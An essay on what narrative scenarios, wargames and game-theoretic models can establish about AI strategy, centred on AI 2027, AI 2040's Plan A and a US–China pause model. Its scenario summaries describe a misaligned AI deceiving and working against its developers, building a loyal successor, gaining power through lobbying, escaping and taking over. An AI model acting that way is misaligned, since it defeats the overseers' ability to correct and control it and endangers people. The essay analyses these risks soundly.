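# What Scenarios, Wargames and Game Models Can Establish About AI Strategy

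## Three methods and the kinds of claim they could support

AI strategy covers the choices that governments, companies and others make about how fast, how safely and with whom to develop advanced AI. People who work on it have to judge situations nobody has yet seen, such as a race between states to build the strongest systems, or a treaty to limit those systems. They therefore write detailed stories of the future, have people act out crises, and build mathematical models of how rivals choose.

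Researchers have now used all three methods to study whether the United States and China would keep an agreement to slow AI development.

### One question, three treatments

A narrative scenario is a written, step-by-step account of one way the future could go. AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, published in July 2026, is a scenario about this agreement, which it calls Plan A. The two governments strike a deal in 2029, pause AI development at the level of top human experts in 2035, and resume it in 2040. Superintelligence, AI that outperforms the best humans at virtually every intellectual task, then arrives ten years later than it otherwise would have. The blogger Scott Alexander, who contributed some of the text, explains the reasoning in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*. Neither side trusts the other, so each sends auditors into the other's data centres. Between them they trace about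 98.5 per cent of existing AI chips, and a cheat training in secret on the remaining 1.5 per cent would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. A scenario writer shows one way the agreement could hold, and has to find a mechanism or a motive at each point where a reader would expect it to break.

A wargame is an exercise in which people play opposing or differing roles and their decisions change what happens next. Rubel (2006) points out in *The Epistemology of War Gaming* that a computer simulation running by itself is not a wargame, though players may use one. Wargames about AI are usually short tabletop exercises that consist mostly of discussion. Rules, dice or a facilitator's judgement determine the results of the players' actions. This step is called adjudication, and one complete playing of the game is called a run. To study the agreement this way, an organiser has one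 player act as the American president and another as the Chinese leader, and watches what they do with it. Daniel Kokotajlo, who heads the AI Futures Project, described his group's games in a July 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* (*AI 2027* was the group's earlier scenario, a forecast). He recalled about 100 runs. About ten of them began with the two countries having already informally agreed to something like Plan A, and these went much better on average than the others. A couple still went badly. In one, the governments restricted the amount of computing power for AI but could not see what the remaining computing power was being used for. Safety research made little progress, a new administration lifted the restrictions a few years later, and the AIs took over.

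A formal game model is a mathematical description of players, options, information and payoffs, from which the modeller deduces conclusions. A payoff is the number the modeller gives to how much a player values an outcome. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) uses such a model to test agreements like Plan A. In its main example, each country gets 2.5 if both pause and 1.0 if both race. If one secretly advances while the other waits, and is not caught, it gets 3.2 and the other gets 0.6. With no monitoring, each country does better by advancing, whether the other waits (3.2 against 2.5) or advances (1.0 against 0.6). This is a Prisoner's Dilemma. An equilibrium is a set of choices from which no player gains by changing only their own choice. The only equilibrium here is that both race, even though both would be better off if both paused.

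Monitoring changes the calculation because the other side may discover a secret advance in time to restart its own programme. Gan shows that the two countries can then sustain a pause if the monitoring needed to deter cheating costs no more than either country gains from cooperating. But computing power keeps growing during the pause, so the time a cheating country needs to catch up with the paused leader falls from 12 months at the start to 5.74 months two years in. Deterring cheating takes more monitoring as that time gets shorter, and in the example the monitoring costs more than the gains from cooperating after month 18.9. Halving the cost of monitoring moves that date to month 31.8, and doubling it rules out cooperation from the first day.

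### Common origins

Military wargaming is centuries old, but much of the three methods' shared history took place at RAND, the American policy research organisation, in the 1950s and 1960s. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), itself a RAND report, recounts that the mathematicians Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher devised the Prisoner's Dilemma there in 1950. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) credits Herman Kahn with pioneering scenario analysis at RAND in the 1960s. Analysts were also gaming nuclear catastrophes in that decade. RAND also runs exercises about artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do roughly every intellectual task a human can.

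The economist Thomas Schelling used game theory in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) to explain threats, promises and deadlock between rivals, and in the early 1960s he also ran crisis games for American officials. In 1961, he and Morton Halperin defined arms control as cooperation between potential enemies, the kind of cooperation Plan A would require.

Scenarios then moved into business. Shell had been using them before the 1973 oil crisis, and Gruetzemacher and colleagues credit them with helping the company come through it much better than its competitors. Shell's approach, which descends from Kahn's, became the best-known school of scenario planning. Its reputation depends heavily on that one episode, which Pierre Wack, a Shell planner, made famous in two articles in 1985.

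### Why direct evidence is missing

Nuclear strategists had never seen two nuclear powers fight a nuclear war. AI strategists are in a similar position, because no two states have yet agreed to limit frontier AI. In its agenda for a US–China dialogue in September 2026, the Center for American Progress asked for an emergency line between the governments, a working group and a joint statement, all of which fall far short of a treaty.

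Older agreements offer conflicting analogies. Gan cites the limits on Soviet and American strategic arms and the Montreal Protocol on ozone-depleting chemicals as proof that rivals can bind themselves. Alexander, in the Astral Codex Ten essay, notes that the START and New START arms treaties lasted a few decades before the last of them expired in 2026, while the nuclear deal with Iran lasted barely two years. It is also unclear how well these analogies apply to AI. Kokotajlo argues in the 80,000 Hours interview that a nuclear arsenal is very unlikely to harm its owner, whereas a state could lose control of its own AI. If governments came to believe they could lose control, they would have a reason for restraint that the nuclear powers lacked.

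An agreement would also depend on only two governments and a handful of people within each. If it were reached and then collapsed, an observer could hardly tell from that single case whether such deals tend to collapse or whether this one failed because of a particular president or a dispute over Taiwan.

Secrecy would spoil even that case. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) works from the assumption that a state might spend billions of dollars to defeat verification. A successful violation leaves no public trace, so several years without a reported violation would be weak evidence that both sides had complied.

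The technology also keeps changing, so experience from the first year of an agreement would be a poor guide to the third. In Gan's example, inspectors who need ten months to detect a secret advance are fast enough at the start of the pause but too slow a year later, when a cheat can catch up in 8.61 months.

### Five kinds of claim

No method can observe the agreement, so readers have to ask what kind of claim each one could support. Five kinds come up often, and they need different support.

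A claim of possibility is that something could happen, for example that the United States or China could run a covert AI project during a shutdown that both had carried out. Kokotajlo recalls three or four runs that ended in roughly that state, with most data centres closed, a secret project working on a few smuggled chips, and a rogue AI hiding on the internet. One coherent path is enough to support such a claim, and to refute it a critic must find a step that cannot occur. This is the easiest of the five kinds of claim to establish, but it is still useful to someone drafting an agreement who had not thought of the case.

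A claim of implication is that if certain assumptions hold, something follows. One example is Gan's result that a pause can be an equilibrium until month 18.9. Anyone can check it by working through the algebra, without knowing anything about Beijing or Washington. The word "can" matters because mutual racing is also an equilibrium throughout, and the model doesn't determine which of the two occurs.

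Claims of behaviour concern what people in a given position tend to choose. Gruetzemacher and colleagues base one on 43 games of Intelligence Rising, a tabletop exercise about a race between states and technology companies. They report that even with agreements in place to slow progress, players struggled to establish trust and often deceived each other. The evidence is what the game's three lead facilitators recalled under structured questioning by an independent party. It bears directly on how players behaved, but whether heads of government would do the same is a question of external validity, meaning how far a result from a game, experiment or model holds outside it.

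A claim of probability puts a number, or a word such as "likely", on an outcome. Plan A gives its scenario, or something like it, a 5 to 20 per cent chance of happening. That figure is a judgement rather than a result of the scenario, and more convincing detail would be no reason to raise it. Counting the games that opened with a handshake cannot supply a probability either, because the organisers chose that opening.

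The last kind of claim is a recommendation that one policy is better than another. AI Futures Project describes Plan A as "a recommendation, not a prediction". Supporting a recommendation requires a comparison with the alternatives, some view of what counts as better, and usually claims of the other kinds. Kokotajlo says that he would lean towards Plan S, a much longer shutdown, if he came to believe deals between the two powers could last for decades. His preference for Plan A therefore depends partly on a guess about how long treaties survive. Opponents also combine different kinds of claim. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) calls a grand bargain on AI between the two countries "neither realistic nor desirable". That the bargain is unrealistic is a claim about probability, while that it is undesirable is part of a recommendation, and a reader could accept either without the other.

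### Premises and results

A premise is an assumption that goes into a scenario, game or model, and a result is what comes out of it. Every method needs premises, so using them is not a flaw, but it is a mistake to read a premise as a result.

In *AI 2040*, it is hard to tell premises from results. Alexander says that America is wise "by narrative fiat", while its rivals must behave believably, and Kokotajlo told Lawfare in August 2026 that the story assumes the government does what his group recommends. The American offer is therefore a premise. China's acceptance is closer to a result, because the group reasoned that China shares some of the worries about AI and that an enforced tie suits the side that is behind. Still, that result rests only on the group's own sense of what is plausible. One critic, in the LessWrong post *AI 2040 is it actually a deal*, complained of not knowing which parts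 were predictions and which were hopes. Kokotajlo has conceded that the group could have been clearer. He says that everything apart from the main recommendations is a prediction of what would follow if governments adopted them.

What a wargame can show depends partly on what the organisers announced before the first turn. In the ten or so Plan A runs, they announced a deal between the United States and China, so those runs can show something about what players do after a deal, but not that the two powers would seek one. In a number of the other runs, the organisers stipulated no agreement, and the players for the two countries still agreed on a shutdown, often after an AI had escaped and usually too late.

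An advantage of formal models is that their premises are explicit. Abraham and colleagues find that two countries racing to AGI face a Prisoner's Dilemma or just a coordination problem, depending on whether the assumed reward for being first outweighs the assumed shared risk. Gan acknowledges that no evidence guides the values given to national survival and strategic control. Less obviously, Gan's model treats it as a strategic loss if a cheating rival overtakes the paused leader, even temporarily. Yet in the same calibration, a leader that paused for the full 36 months while its rival cheated from the first day would still reach the final milestone first, in month 39.6, so the rival's secret advance is not decisive if finishing first is what matters.

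One method can also borrow premises from another. Gan takes the six-month gap between leader and follower, and the 12 months the follower needs to catch up, from the AI Futures Project, so the model is not an independent check on that group's account of the race. Plan A's pause lasts 60 months and Gan's example supports less than 19, because they make different assumptions about cheating. Gan's cheat secretly runs its whole normal programme, while the cheat in Plan A has only the 1.5 per cent of chips that the inspectors failed to find. How much computing power a state could hide is a factual question about chips, sales records and inspections, which neither the scenario nor the model can answer.

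## How narrative scenarios are written and what a coherent one shows

A scenario writer can follow one path forward from the present, asking at each point what would come next, or pick the questions that seem most uncertain and write a separate story for each set of answers. The AI Futures Project mostly uses the first method, while governments and think tanks usually use the second.

### Writing forward from the present

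In *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) set out their best guess of how superhuman AI would arrive. They started from the present day and wrote the period up to mid-2025, then asked what would happen next and wrote the following period, and so on until they reached an ending. They then scrapped the draft and started again, repeating this many times without aiming at any particular ending, until they had a story they found plausible. Starting again is useful because a late step may be believable only if something else happened years earlier. In the notes to the web edition, they also report drawing on about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people.

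The story follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, which focuses on building AIs that speed up AI research. By early 2026 its algorithms are improving 50 per cent faster than they would without AI help. China merges its best researchers into a single national project, and in February 2027 its spies steal OpenBrain's newest model. A month later OpenBrain has an AI that codes better than any human, and runs 200,000 copies of it. By September it has 300,000 copies of a successor, Agent-4, and makes a year's worth of algorithmic progress every week. Agent-4 is misaligned, meaning its goals differ from the ones its developers tried to give it, and the safety team finds signs that it is working against them. The Chinese project is only two months behind. In October a whistleblower leaks the team's memo, and a committee of company and government officials has to decide whether to keep using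 Agent-4.

In the "race" ending, which the AI Futures Project wrote first, the committee votes 6–4 to carry on. Agent-4 designs a successor loyal to it, which becomes a trusted adviser to most of the American government. The American and Chinese AIs run a huge arms build-up, then negotiate a peace deal that is really a bargain between the two AIs. In 2030 the system they jointly designed wipes out humanity, mostly with biological weapons.

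In the "slowdown" ending, the vote goes 6–4 the other way. Researchers isolate copies of Agent-4, catch them telling contradictory lies and shut the system down. They replace it with a less capable AI whose reasoning they can read in English, and the President gives OpenBrain the computing power of its American rivals. By April 2028 the company has a superintelligence that does what it is told. A treaty with China follows and poverty disappears, though a tiny group of people controls the AIs.

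AI 2027 becomes more speculative as its story advances. Up to the end of 2026 it mostly extends existing trends in computing power, algorithms and test scores. In 2027 AI begins to speed up AI research, and its authors thought that year's progress could plausibly be about five times slower or faster than they wrote it. From October 2027 the story relies on guesses about the strategies of AIs more capable than the best humans, which they compare to predicting the moves of a much better chess player. The trends are therefore a reason to take the early chapters seriously, but they lend little support to the last ones.

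The authors wrote the race ending by following what seemed most plausible to them. For the slowdown ending, they began from the same starting point but fixed the outcome, with humans staying in control, and looked for the most likely route to it. They did not recommend that route, although they thought slowing down was the better vote.

### Sets of scenarios

The other approach comes from scenario planning. *Scenario planning for AI x-risk*, a post from the research group Convergence Analysis, describes this as a family of methods for evaluating strategies across several plausible futures. It argues that neither AI expertise nor forecasting methods yield reliable predictions about AI, so a strategist should not rely entirely on one forecast.

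*The future of AI*, by the Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, contains five such scenarios. They vary in whether AI progress is fast or gradual and whether development is centralised or decentralised. The outcomes range from a new "AI winter", a slump in progress, to an intelligence explosion, in which AIs rapidly build better AIs. Each scenario's year-by-year storyline splits into two paths, for ten endings in all.

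To build its set of scenarios, the Centre for Future Generations started with morphological analysis, in which the analyst lists the possible values of each variable and looks for combinations that hold together. Outside experts then commented in structured sessions loosely based on the Delphi method, in which a panel gives its views over several rounds. The Centre also consulted the *AI 2027* team. Two either-or variables give only four combinations, so the Centre must have relied on its own judgement for at least part of its set of five, which suggests why it does not claim that its method is replicable.

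Scenario writers rely even more on judgement when there are more variables. GO-Science, the British government's science office, built its latest set, *AI Scenarios 2030* (June 2026), from six critical uncertainties. Each is an axis between two extremes, according to Global Government Forum's *UK government sets out five AI scenarios to stress-test policy*. That makes 64 combinations of extremes, which the office reduced to five narratives through research and expert judgement. It left out any action by the British government so that a department can test how its own policy would fare in each narrative.

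Unlike a single story, a set like this is good for finding policies that hold up in different futures. In July 2026 the Partnership on AI, a non-profit organisation, brought 46 people from AI companies, trade unions and other bodies to Washington. According to the Partnership's *Planning for More Than One Future*, the participants mapped two very different scenarios and worked backwards to actions worth taking in 2026 whichever came about.

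A set of scenarios varies only the factors its writers chose at the outset, so it may leave out the one that matters most. The number of scenarios with a given outcome also doesn't show how likely that outcome is. If three out of five scenarios include a crisis, that is because the writers wanted to examine three crises.

### Scenario scrutiny

In *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy* (October 2025), the AI Futures Project proposed using single stories to test policies as well. The group asks anyone with a plan for advanced AI to write a plausible scenario in which the plan makes the world better. It thinks many plans would fail this test, and that trying to write the scenario would show their advocates the weak points. It considers even a one-page story better than none.

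Some proposals have very little substance. Someone who calls for the "democratic, multinational development of AGI" may find when they try to describe it that they have not decided who would build what. The group calls such proposals applause lights because they mainly appeal to values nobody objects to.

Writing a scenario can also show that a proposal depends on a bad analogy. Governments might expect retraining programmes to suffice again because earlier waves of automation created new kinds of work. But in a scenario where AI automates all office work, the displaced workers move into manual jobs while the AIs that replaced them start trying to solve robotics. The writer then has to say how long the manual jobs last, and the case for retraining starts to look weak.

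Sometimes advocates have not asked what happens after they succeed. Many American strategies aim to beat China to AGI, and the group quotes the essayist Gwern's question, "Then what?" If the United States reached AGI a year before China, the American government would have to decide how to use that year. It could sabotage the Chinese programme, sell China the technology or simply enjoy the economic growth. Each choice leads to a different world, and a plan to "win the race" leaves that choice open.

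Writing the story also exposes optimistic assumptions, especially where somebody fails to follow their incentives for no apparent reason. A treaty's advocates might forget that countries that would otherwise be racing will probably look for ways to break it. The group checks for such assumptions by asking at each stage whether every actor has already done whatever best serves its interests. Readers can also ask "what if" questions about the story, such as what would happen if a company's chief executive secretly wanted to be a dictator.

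The group's best example of an inconsistency comes from its own work. While drafting the scenario that became *AI 2040*, the group wanted the United States and China to agree to a pause before either had an AI that could outperform the best human programmers. It then realised that a robust agreement would be much harder without technology for checking compliance, much of which did not yet exist. So it added a crash programme to develop the technology earlier in the story, an "Operation Warp Speed for Verification". This realisation also changed which policies the group thought were urgent in the real world. The group could easily have missed the problem if it had only argued for a pause in the abstract, because that would not have required putting events in order.

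Finally, a policy may do nothing about the main danger. The group's example is legal liability for AI companies, which it considers in the autumn of 2027 as described in *AI 2027*. OpenBrain can keep using an AI that may be misaligned, or shut it down and lose its lead to China. A liability law might have prevented some risky product launches earlier, but it does not help with this choice. The group accepts that an advocate of liability may be worried about something else, such as criminals misusing AI, or may want the law only as one part of a larger package. For such a modest policy, the group suggests finding a story in which it does make a difference, then asking how likely that story is and how much the writer had to contrive events to produce it.

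### *AI 2040: Plan A*

*AI 2040* is the AI Futures Project's attempt to pass its own test. It describes a 2027 and 2028 much like the present, except that AI becomes the leading issue in the American election. The new president then has several options. Under Plan D, the default, the companies keep racing. Under Plan C, the United States slows down by a few months, which is as much as its lead over China allows. Under Plan B, it also sabotages Chinese AI to gain more time. Plan S is a long shutdown, and Plan A is a deal with China.

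Alexander describes the first steps of the deal in the Astral Codex Ten essay. The two governments jointly control the supply of new chips by telling the few firms that design and make them to sell only to licensed customers. The existing chips they have traced go to licensed data centres, and the equipment to monitor these would take another year or two to develop. Existing companies keep training and selling AI, but under a capability ceiling that both countries raise at the same rate.

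Kokotajlo adds two conditions in the 80,000 Hours interview. First, companies must publish how they train their models and what goes on in their research data centres, though customers' conversations stay private. Second, if the deal breaks down, each side must be able to destroy the computing power the other has added since the deal began. The United States could, for example, build its new data centres in Mongolia and China could build its own in Canada, where an attack on them would be less likely to start a world war.

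During the pause in the later 2030s, billions of AIs at the level of top human experts work on alignment, the problem of giving AIs the intended goals. They work in secure data centres, where AIs from other companies and countries watch them. AIs also do most other work. By 2036 or 2037 only 8 per cent of Americans have jobs, and the rest live on a citizens' dividend that starts at $25,000 a year in 2033 and reaches $1.6 million by 2035. Around 2040, once researchers are confident in the AIs' alignment, the governments give them the final say over matters such as launching nuclear weapons, while human leaders keep control of ordinary policy. Superintelligence follows soon after. If the alignment problem is still unsolved around 2040, the pause can go on.

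Planned Obsolescence's *Total research transparency would be nice*, a blog post about the plan, describes it as essentially an arms control deal, "an old and simple idea" that the group has tried to work out how to implement. The detail makes the plan easier to criticise, and Kokotajlo has since changed his mind about part of it. He now thinks the United States should regulate its own companies first and then ask China to match it, because China would take the offer more seriously and there may not be time to wait for a treaty. The deal in the story begins in 2029, which is too late by his median estimate that AI research will be fully automated by the end of 2028.

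The comparison with the other plans is weaker than the plan itself. The group wrote short scenarios for Plans B, C and D in which negotiations with China fail because the United States won't let China verify American compliance, whereas in Plan A the United States allows it. This makes it hard to judge whether Plan A is better, because some of the difference may come from that one choice by the writers rather than from the plans.

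A reader commenting on the group's announcement objected more broadly that the politics is underexplored. In the story, by 2028 American leaders see AI as a race to superintelligence that they can handle only by working with China. The commenter thinks real politicians are likely to treat AI and China as separate subjects. The commenter also could not find a branch in which the government takes over the AI companies, and argues that the law allows it, the companies are unpopular, and the candidate with the simplest answer may win an election about AI. Finally, the commenter doubts that a government that believed in superintelligence would leave it in private hands, and sees no reason for a government that didn't believe in it to make the deal.

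That last step goes too far, since governments already let private firms build warplanes and run nuclear reactors under close supervision. The rest of the objection is strong, and it follows from the group's own test. A president elected on a promise to deal with AI has an obvious incentive to seize the companies, so the story ought to explain why this one doesn't. The group had thought of something similar, because in the slowdown ending of *AI 2027* the President uses the Defense Production Act to merge the leading American companies, a move described there as a soft nationalisation. A state takeover would also work directly against one of Plan A's aims, which is to have many companies in many countries at a similar level so that nobody holds a monopoly on advanced AI.

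If America's good judgement is a premise of the story, then the story is no evidence that American politics would produce such a plan.

### From a coherent story to a real possibility

A good story can answer someone who says "I cannot see how that could happen." Many people doubt that an AI could take over because they cannot imagine a computer program talking its users into betraying their country. In *AI 2027*, the AI gains power through office politics and lobbying, by giving useful advice and trading favours. *AI 2027* points out that the plot would still work if the AI were no better at this than a typical corporate lobbyist, so the story does not depend on superhuman persuasion, the step that critics were most likely to reject.

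Even so, a story can be free of contradictions and still describe something impossible, such as a perpetual motion machine. To show that the events could happen, the author needs support for each step from outside the story. *AI 2027* provides some for its slowdown ending, in which AIs direct the conversion of car factories to make robots. It notes that the United States builds about a million cars a month, so a tenth of its car factories might turn out 100,000 robots, and it cites the conversion of factories in the Second World War as a precedent. A sceptic can check and dispute these figures.

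For other steps in the scenario, there was little to check. Agent-4 reasons in long strings of numbers that humans cannot read, which is a large part of why its developers lose track of what it is doing. AI 2027 expresses the belief that, at the time of writing, no leading company had built a frontier model that worked this way. It also acknowledges that the story would be "importantly different and more optimistic" if AIs went on reasoning in mostly faithful English. The story is equally coherent whether or not reasoning in unreadable numbers ever becomes practical.

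The slowdown ending shows that a scenario can be coherent even when its own authors think it unlikely. In it, OpenBrain goes from discovering that its AI is misaligned to having an aligned superintelligence in about six months. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Kokotajlo said that solving alignment would probably take more than a year, and he was incredulous that anyone would expect to do it in three months. He and his colleagues could still write a detailed, readable account of success because they were free to decide that the research went well.

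Scrutinising a plan's scenario tells us more when the plan fails than when it passes. Suppose that 95 per cent of good plans can be given a plausible success story, and that 70 per cent of bad plans can too, since a skilled writer can make most things look workable. Someone who starts out thinking a plan is equally likely to be good or bad should raise the chance that it is good only to 58 per cent after reading such a story, but lower it to 14 per cent if the plan's advocates try and fail to write one. These percentages are made up, but the imbalance remains as long as bad plans can usually pass. The AI Futures Project makes the same point with a comparison to building contracts. A client can reasonably refuse to consider a bid that comes without a blueprint, but would not award the contract merely because a bidder supplied one.

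Failure is not conclusive either. The advocates may lack imagination, or they may have tried to fit the plan into someone else's picture of the future, as the group did with liability. Things could also go well in a way that nobody could have written down beforehand. Kokotajlo himself expects that if people do manage the arrival of superintelligence, they will do it by muddling through. He still thinks making detailed plans is good preparation, as it is in war, even though no war goes according to plan.

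The AI Futures Project acknowledges several drawbacks of the method. Readers of a story can't tell which parts the writers are sure of and which they guessed, or which details the argument needs and which were added for colour, so debate can get stuck on trivia. Notes and supplements help, but they add to the reading time, and busy officials can already read a list of principles much faster than a scenario. Writers may also grow more confident simply because they have been concrete, while remaining confused about whatever they glossed over. The group replies that abstract arguments leave even more confusion in place, and that outside reviewers can find some of what remains in a scenario.

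The AI Futures Project thinks the biggest risk of writing scenarios is anchoring on one of them. Even its best guess may be unlikely, and people tend to rate an event as more probable when they can easily imagine it. The group therefore recommends policies that would work in many plausible worlds, and tries to write more than one story. In early 2026 it published *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), a new version of *AI 2027* in which OpenBrain has two American rivals only a month behind it. The original had a single dominant company, but by early 2026 several real companies were competing closely for the lead.

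## How scenarios have matched events and how they sway readers

### Grading *AI 2027*

*AI 2027* put dates and numbers on many of its predictions, so readers can compare them with later events. AI Futures Project, which wrote the scenario, published its own comparison in February 2026, *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026). For each quantitative prediction, the group estimated how fast reality had moved relative to the story. A score of 1 means the predicted pace, and 0.5 means half that pace. For example, the leading company in the story reaches a valuation of $500 billion in June 2025, about two months after *AI 2027* came out. OpenAI was worth that much by October, and the group scored this prediction at 0.44.

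Overall, the quantitative measures had moved at about 65 per cent of the predicted pace. The group based this figure on averages across categories of predictions, which ranged from 58 to 66 per cent. The 15 predictions taken individually have a mean of 75 per cent and a median of 84, but seven of them were about computing power. The group did not want those seven to dominate, because it was less sure what AI companies would achieve with their computing power than how much they would have.

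One of the slow measures was SWE-bench Verified, a test in which AIs fix real faults in software. The group had predicted that the best score would rise from 72 per cent to 85 per cent by mid-2025. It rose only to 74.5 per cent, less than a fifth of the predicted gain. Revenue grew slightly faster than predicted. OpenAI was earning about $20 billion a year, and the forecast was $18 billion. The evaluation group METR measures the length of the programming tasks that AIs can complete 80 per cent of the time. That length grew at 1.04 times the predicted pace, or 0.66 times if judged against the original scenario's graph, which contained an error.

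The scenario scored only 0.17 on uplift, meaning how much AI speeds up AI research. Most of the shortfall came from the group later deciding that AI was helping researchers less in early 2025 than it had thought, so its estimate for the end of 2025 was close to its original estimate for the start of the story. The error is still serious because the later chapters depend on uplift more than on any other number.

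Most of the descriptive predictions were on pace, though the race between companies was closer than in the scenario. The scenario puts OpenBrain's rivals three to nine months behind it, whereas the group thought the real leader was at most two months ahead. In the scenario, the leap from fully automated coding to superintelligence takes up most of 2027. If progress continued at 65 per cent of the scenario's pace, that leap would happen between late 2027 and mid-2029. The group moved this range to between mid-2028 and mid-2030 to allow for slower growth in computing power and staff.

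An earlier outside check, *Checking in on AI-2027* (2025), was more generous and found events only about a month behind the scenario. It credited the AI model Claude Opus 4.1 with 80 per cent on SWE-bench Verified in August 2025, while the AI Futures Project gave the same model 74.5. The two figures differ largely over whether to count scores from runs in which a model makes many attempts at once and submits the best. Readers also pointed out that a month is a large error for a prediction made only four or five months ahead.

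### The comparison up to December 2026

An independent tracker followed 53 of the scenario's predictions for about a year. It rated 27 as confirmed, ahead of schedule or on track, four as behind, and 22 as still emerging or too early to test. The person who runs it noticed that predictions about safety, security and governance were coming true early, while most of those about capabilities were late. The main example of an early one involves Claude Mythos Preview, a model from the AI company Anthropic, which found thousands of unknown security flaws in software. This happened about a year before the scenario's date for it, early 2027. But finding security flaws is itself a capability, so the pattern depends partly on how the tracker classifies predictions.

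The AI Futures Project's own forecasts grew longer during 2025, then shortened again. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) forecasts when an AI company would rather lay off all its human programmers than stop using AI for coding. Kokotajlo's median estimate moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. The group graded the scenario again after *AI 2040* came out, and now estimated that events were moving at 70 to 90 per cent of the predicted pace. Part of the rise since February came from dropping some expired predictions, including the mid-2025 test scores the group had missed. The biggest error was now in predicting how prominent AI would be in the public mind. The group also found no sign that China had merged its AI projects, as it does in the scenario in mid-2026.

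A forecast that runs 20 per cent too fast may still be more accurate than most others. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared *AI 2027* with other forecasts and ranked it among the most accurate. Superforecasters, people with excellent forecasting records, expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined annual revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but the two companies had passed $100 billion by July. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median estimate for when AI would solve a mathematical problem on the level of the Millennium Prize problems was about 2054. OpenAI published an AI-generated solution to one of the Prize problems in September 2026. Even *AI 2027* underestimated revenue. It predicted that the largest AI company would be earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic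 was earning about $65 billion.

The most important new evidence, on uplift, comes from METR, which spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing about 15 of its employees. METR estimated that the company's models were improving on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before October 2025. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR tentatively attributes about 80 per cent of the current acceleration to help from AI.

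The scenario has AI speeding up software research by a factor of 1.9 at the end of 2026. METR's figure, a doubling, is close to this but covers everything that makes models better, including growth in computing power, while the 1.9 covers only software research. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, argues that if AI has doubled the overall pace without faster growth in computing power, then software progress alone must have sped up by more, perhaps two or three times. On this reading, Anthropic passed the scenario's figure early. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, puts actual progress several months ahead of *AI 2027*.

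The evidence for that is inconclusive. Lorica reports that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how the tests are analysed, and falls to 1.4 when models from other companies are included. Outsiders also cannot check much of the reasoning. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) notes that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Earlier measurements of uplift were difficult too. In a previous METR trial, programmers took longer on tasks when allowed to use AI tools from early 2025, whereas Anthropic's staff later told the company that AI doubled their coding speed. Within nine months, the scenario's uplift forecast went from looking far too fast to looking possibly too slow, and some of that change probably comes from how uplift was measured.

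### *What 2026 Looks Like*

Kokotajlo had written a similar story before, in an August 2021 blog post called *What 2026 Looks Like*. It describes each year from 2022 to 2026 and was also written forward one year at a time. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* cited the earlier post's success to recommend the new scenario, saying "He got it all right" and then listing exceptions.

*Evaluating “What 2026 Looks Like” So Far* (2025) grades 35 predictions for 2022 to 2024. It counts 19 as totally correct, nine as ambiguous or partly correct and seven as totally wrong. Seven of the nine predictions for 2022 were totally correct, as were five of the ten for 2023 and seven of the 16 for 2024. The evaluator spent about an hour on the grading and relied mostly on intuition, so the exact counts mean little, but a decline in accuracy is to be expected as a story gets further from its starting point.

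Kokotajlo reviewed the essay himself in an interview with Collier, *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026* (2026). He had foreseen that developers would turn text predictors into chatbots, then have them write "notes to self" before answering, then combine several into what he called bureaucracies and others now call agent frameworks. He got the order right and the years roughly right. He also expected AI assistants to arrive in 2026 and the United States to restrict chip sales to China, though he predicted the restrictions for 2024 and they came in 2022.

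He did worse on how society would react. In the essay, AI propaganda grows so much that political groups retreat to separate versions of the internet. Kokotajlo told Collier that he was probably wrong about this, but he isn't sure because the people who run networks of fake accounts don't publish their results. He also expected new chip factories to end the chip shortage, and they did not. *AI 2027* shows a roughly similar split, since two of its clearer misses are public attention and the Chinese government's response. These are only two stories by overlapping writers, but the pattern is a concern for anyone using a scenario to plan AI strategy, which is largely about what governments and the public will do.

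### What a good grade is worth

Scenario writers who grade themselves have to decide which sentences count as predictions and how closely events must match them. The AI Futures Project published its individual scores, so others can dispute them, and it graded itself strictly on uplift. But some of the sentences it checked described things that were already true when *AI 2027* came out, such as AI companies writing down rules for how their models should behave. The group admitted that this one was easy. Any long scenario contains many such sentences, and a simple count of correct ones gives them the same weight as the surprising ones.

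People are also more likely to still be reading a 2021 story in 2026 if it matched events well. Suppose that 100 people in 2021 had written stories about the future of AI, each with a 3 per cent chance of doing as well as Kokotajlo's by luck. There would be a 95 per cent chance that at least one did, and people would remember that one. This is less of a problem for Kokotajlo's second story, *AI 2027*, because people were already arguing about it before events could test it.

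Both stories did well mainly on the near future, where rival views often agree. One commenter on *Checking in on AI-2027* doubted that even a "hardcore skeptic" would have expected the scenario to be much less accurate by mid-2025 than it was. Another commenter, also a sceptic, more or less accepted the story up to the start of 2027, when its AIs become able to carry on AI research without people. If a believer in the scenario would have given the events of 2025 an 80 per cent chance and a sceptic 70 per cent, then a reader who was 20 per cent confident in the believer's view should move only to about 22 per cent after seeing those events.

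METR's finding at Anthropic is a better test, because people disagreed about it beforehand. Mowshowitz notes that Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher whose judgement the AI Futures Project partly relies on, had expected AI to speed up progress by only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. If the doubling is real, it should shift opinion much more than a test score from 2025. But it isn't evidence about whether an AI like Agent-4 would turn against its developers, or how a committee would vote on shutting it down. Asked how far his 2021 record should move people towards believing *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo told Collier "certainly not zero, but not infinite either". He said the newer story covers fewer years but arguably more technological change.

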